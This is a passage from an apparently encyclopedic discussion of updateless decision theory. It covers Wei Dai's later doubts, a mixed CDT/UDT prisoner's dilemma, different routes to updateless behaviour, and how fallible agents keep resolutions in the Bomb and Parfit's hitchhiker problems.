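By 2023, Wei Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of as a clear advance. He later withdrew some of this criticism because UDT had looked like a clear advance early on.

One of Wei Dai's doubts was that UDT has no place for people's special concern for themselves, because its utility function can't change when an agent discovers which copy it is. A person looking at the bomb seems to care a great deal about the version of themselves who will burn and very little about possible versions who would have saved $100. He thought this helps explain why UDT's advice looks bizarre to so many people. If he is right, seeing the bomb changes what the person wants as well as what they know,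 and the conflict with the earlier plan is more like the one Ulysses expected. He did not conclude that such people should simply use CDT, because anyone who could rewrite themselves would have an incentive to stop using it.

A second puzzle suggests that a CDT agent would not always want to switch to UDT. Suppose agents meet at random for a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: $30 each for cooperating, $10 each for defecting, and $40 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. Nine tenths of the agents follow UDT, the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. The UDT agents do best by cooperating and average $27 a game, while the CDT agents defect and average $37. A CDT agent that switched to UDT would therefore lose about $10 a game. One reply is that the CDT agents are just profiting from others' mistaken belief that the CDT agents' choices are linked to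 theirs, much as a person profits from being able to cheat undetected.

The example also shows a limit of commitment theory. A CDT agent that makes the great commitment and judges commitments by what they cause will keep defecting, because committing to cooperate would gain it nothing. Schmied treats the choice between CDT and EDT as a separate issue, so the great commitment matches what FDT recommends only if the agent already judges commitments in a suitable way.

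### Different routes to updateless behaviour

An agent that hasn't always been updateless might come to follow UDT's advice for at least four reasons, which lead to different behaviour. One is that it has made a general commitment, which covers only what it learns after committing. Another is that it cares about what happens in worlds it knows are not its own. Such an agent would pay up even on a coin flip whose result it saw before it had heard of UDT, but to pay up on a digit of pi it already knew, it would have to care about a world that contradicts arithmetic.

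The agent might instead suspect that it is a simulation. It can then pay for the sake of its real counterpart without having made any commitment, but it has to estimate the probability that it is the simulation. Or it might find every other theory unacceptable and adopt UDT outright, in which case it would have to choose a prior without relying on what it would have committed to earlier.

These differences make the dispute more than verbal. Two people who have both made the great commitment will act alike when they face a coin tossed afterwards, even if one calls paying rational and the other calls it irrational. But if neither has made any commitment, only the one who thinks paying is rational in itself will pay.

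### Agents that may fail to keep a resolution

The disagreement can also affect how reliably an agent keeps its resolution. A traveller who believes that paying the driver is rational has no argument against paying when he reaches the cash machine. A traveller who believes that paying is irrational but required by a good commitment can see an argument for keeping the money, and his only reason to resist it is loyalty to his past self. A driver who reads faces might trust the first traveller more, while the second has more use for a contract.

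A fallible agent also shouldn't resolve to do everything that a perfectly resolute one would do. Suppose an agent resolves to take Left in Bomb but has a 1% chance of losing its nerve when it sees the bomb. If the predictor's simulation has the same weakness but fails independently, she will predict Right 1% of the time. When she does, the real agent will still keep its resolution 99% of the time and burn. It accepts almost a 1% chance of a horrible death to save $100, so it would do better to plan on taking Right if its *D* is above about $10,000. MacAskill's predictor is so accurate that she would foresee each lapse, so this kind of agent would almost never find a bomb unless it was about to lose its nerve, take Right and survive.

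Parfit's hitchhiker takes no such risk. Suppose he has a 1% chance of weakening in town, and the driver sees this weakness in his face 1% of the time and leaves him behind. When he is left behind, he is no worse off than if he had made no resolution, because he never reaches the cash machine, where he would have to keep it. If he values survival at $1,000,000, his imperfect resolution is still worth about $989,000. An updateless agent that knew of its own weakness would include it in its prior and would also plan to pay the driver and to take Right.
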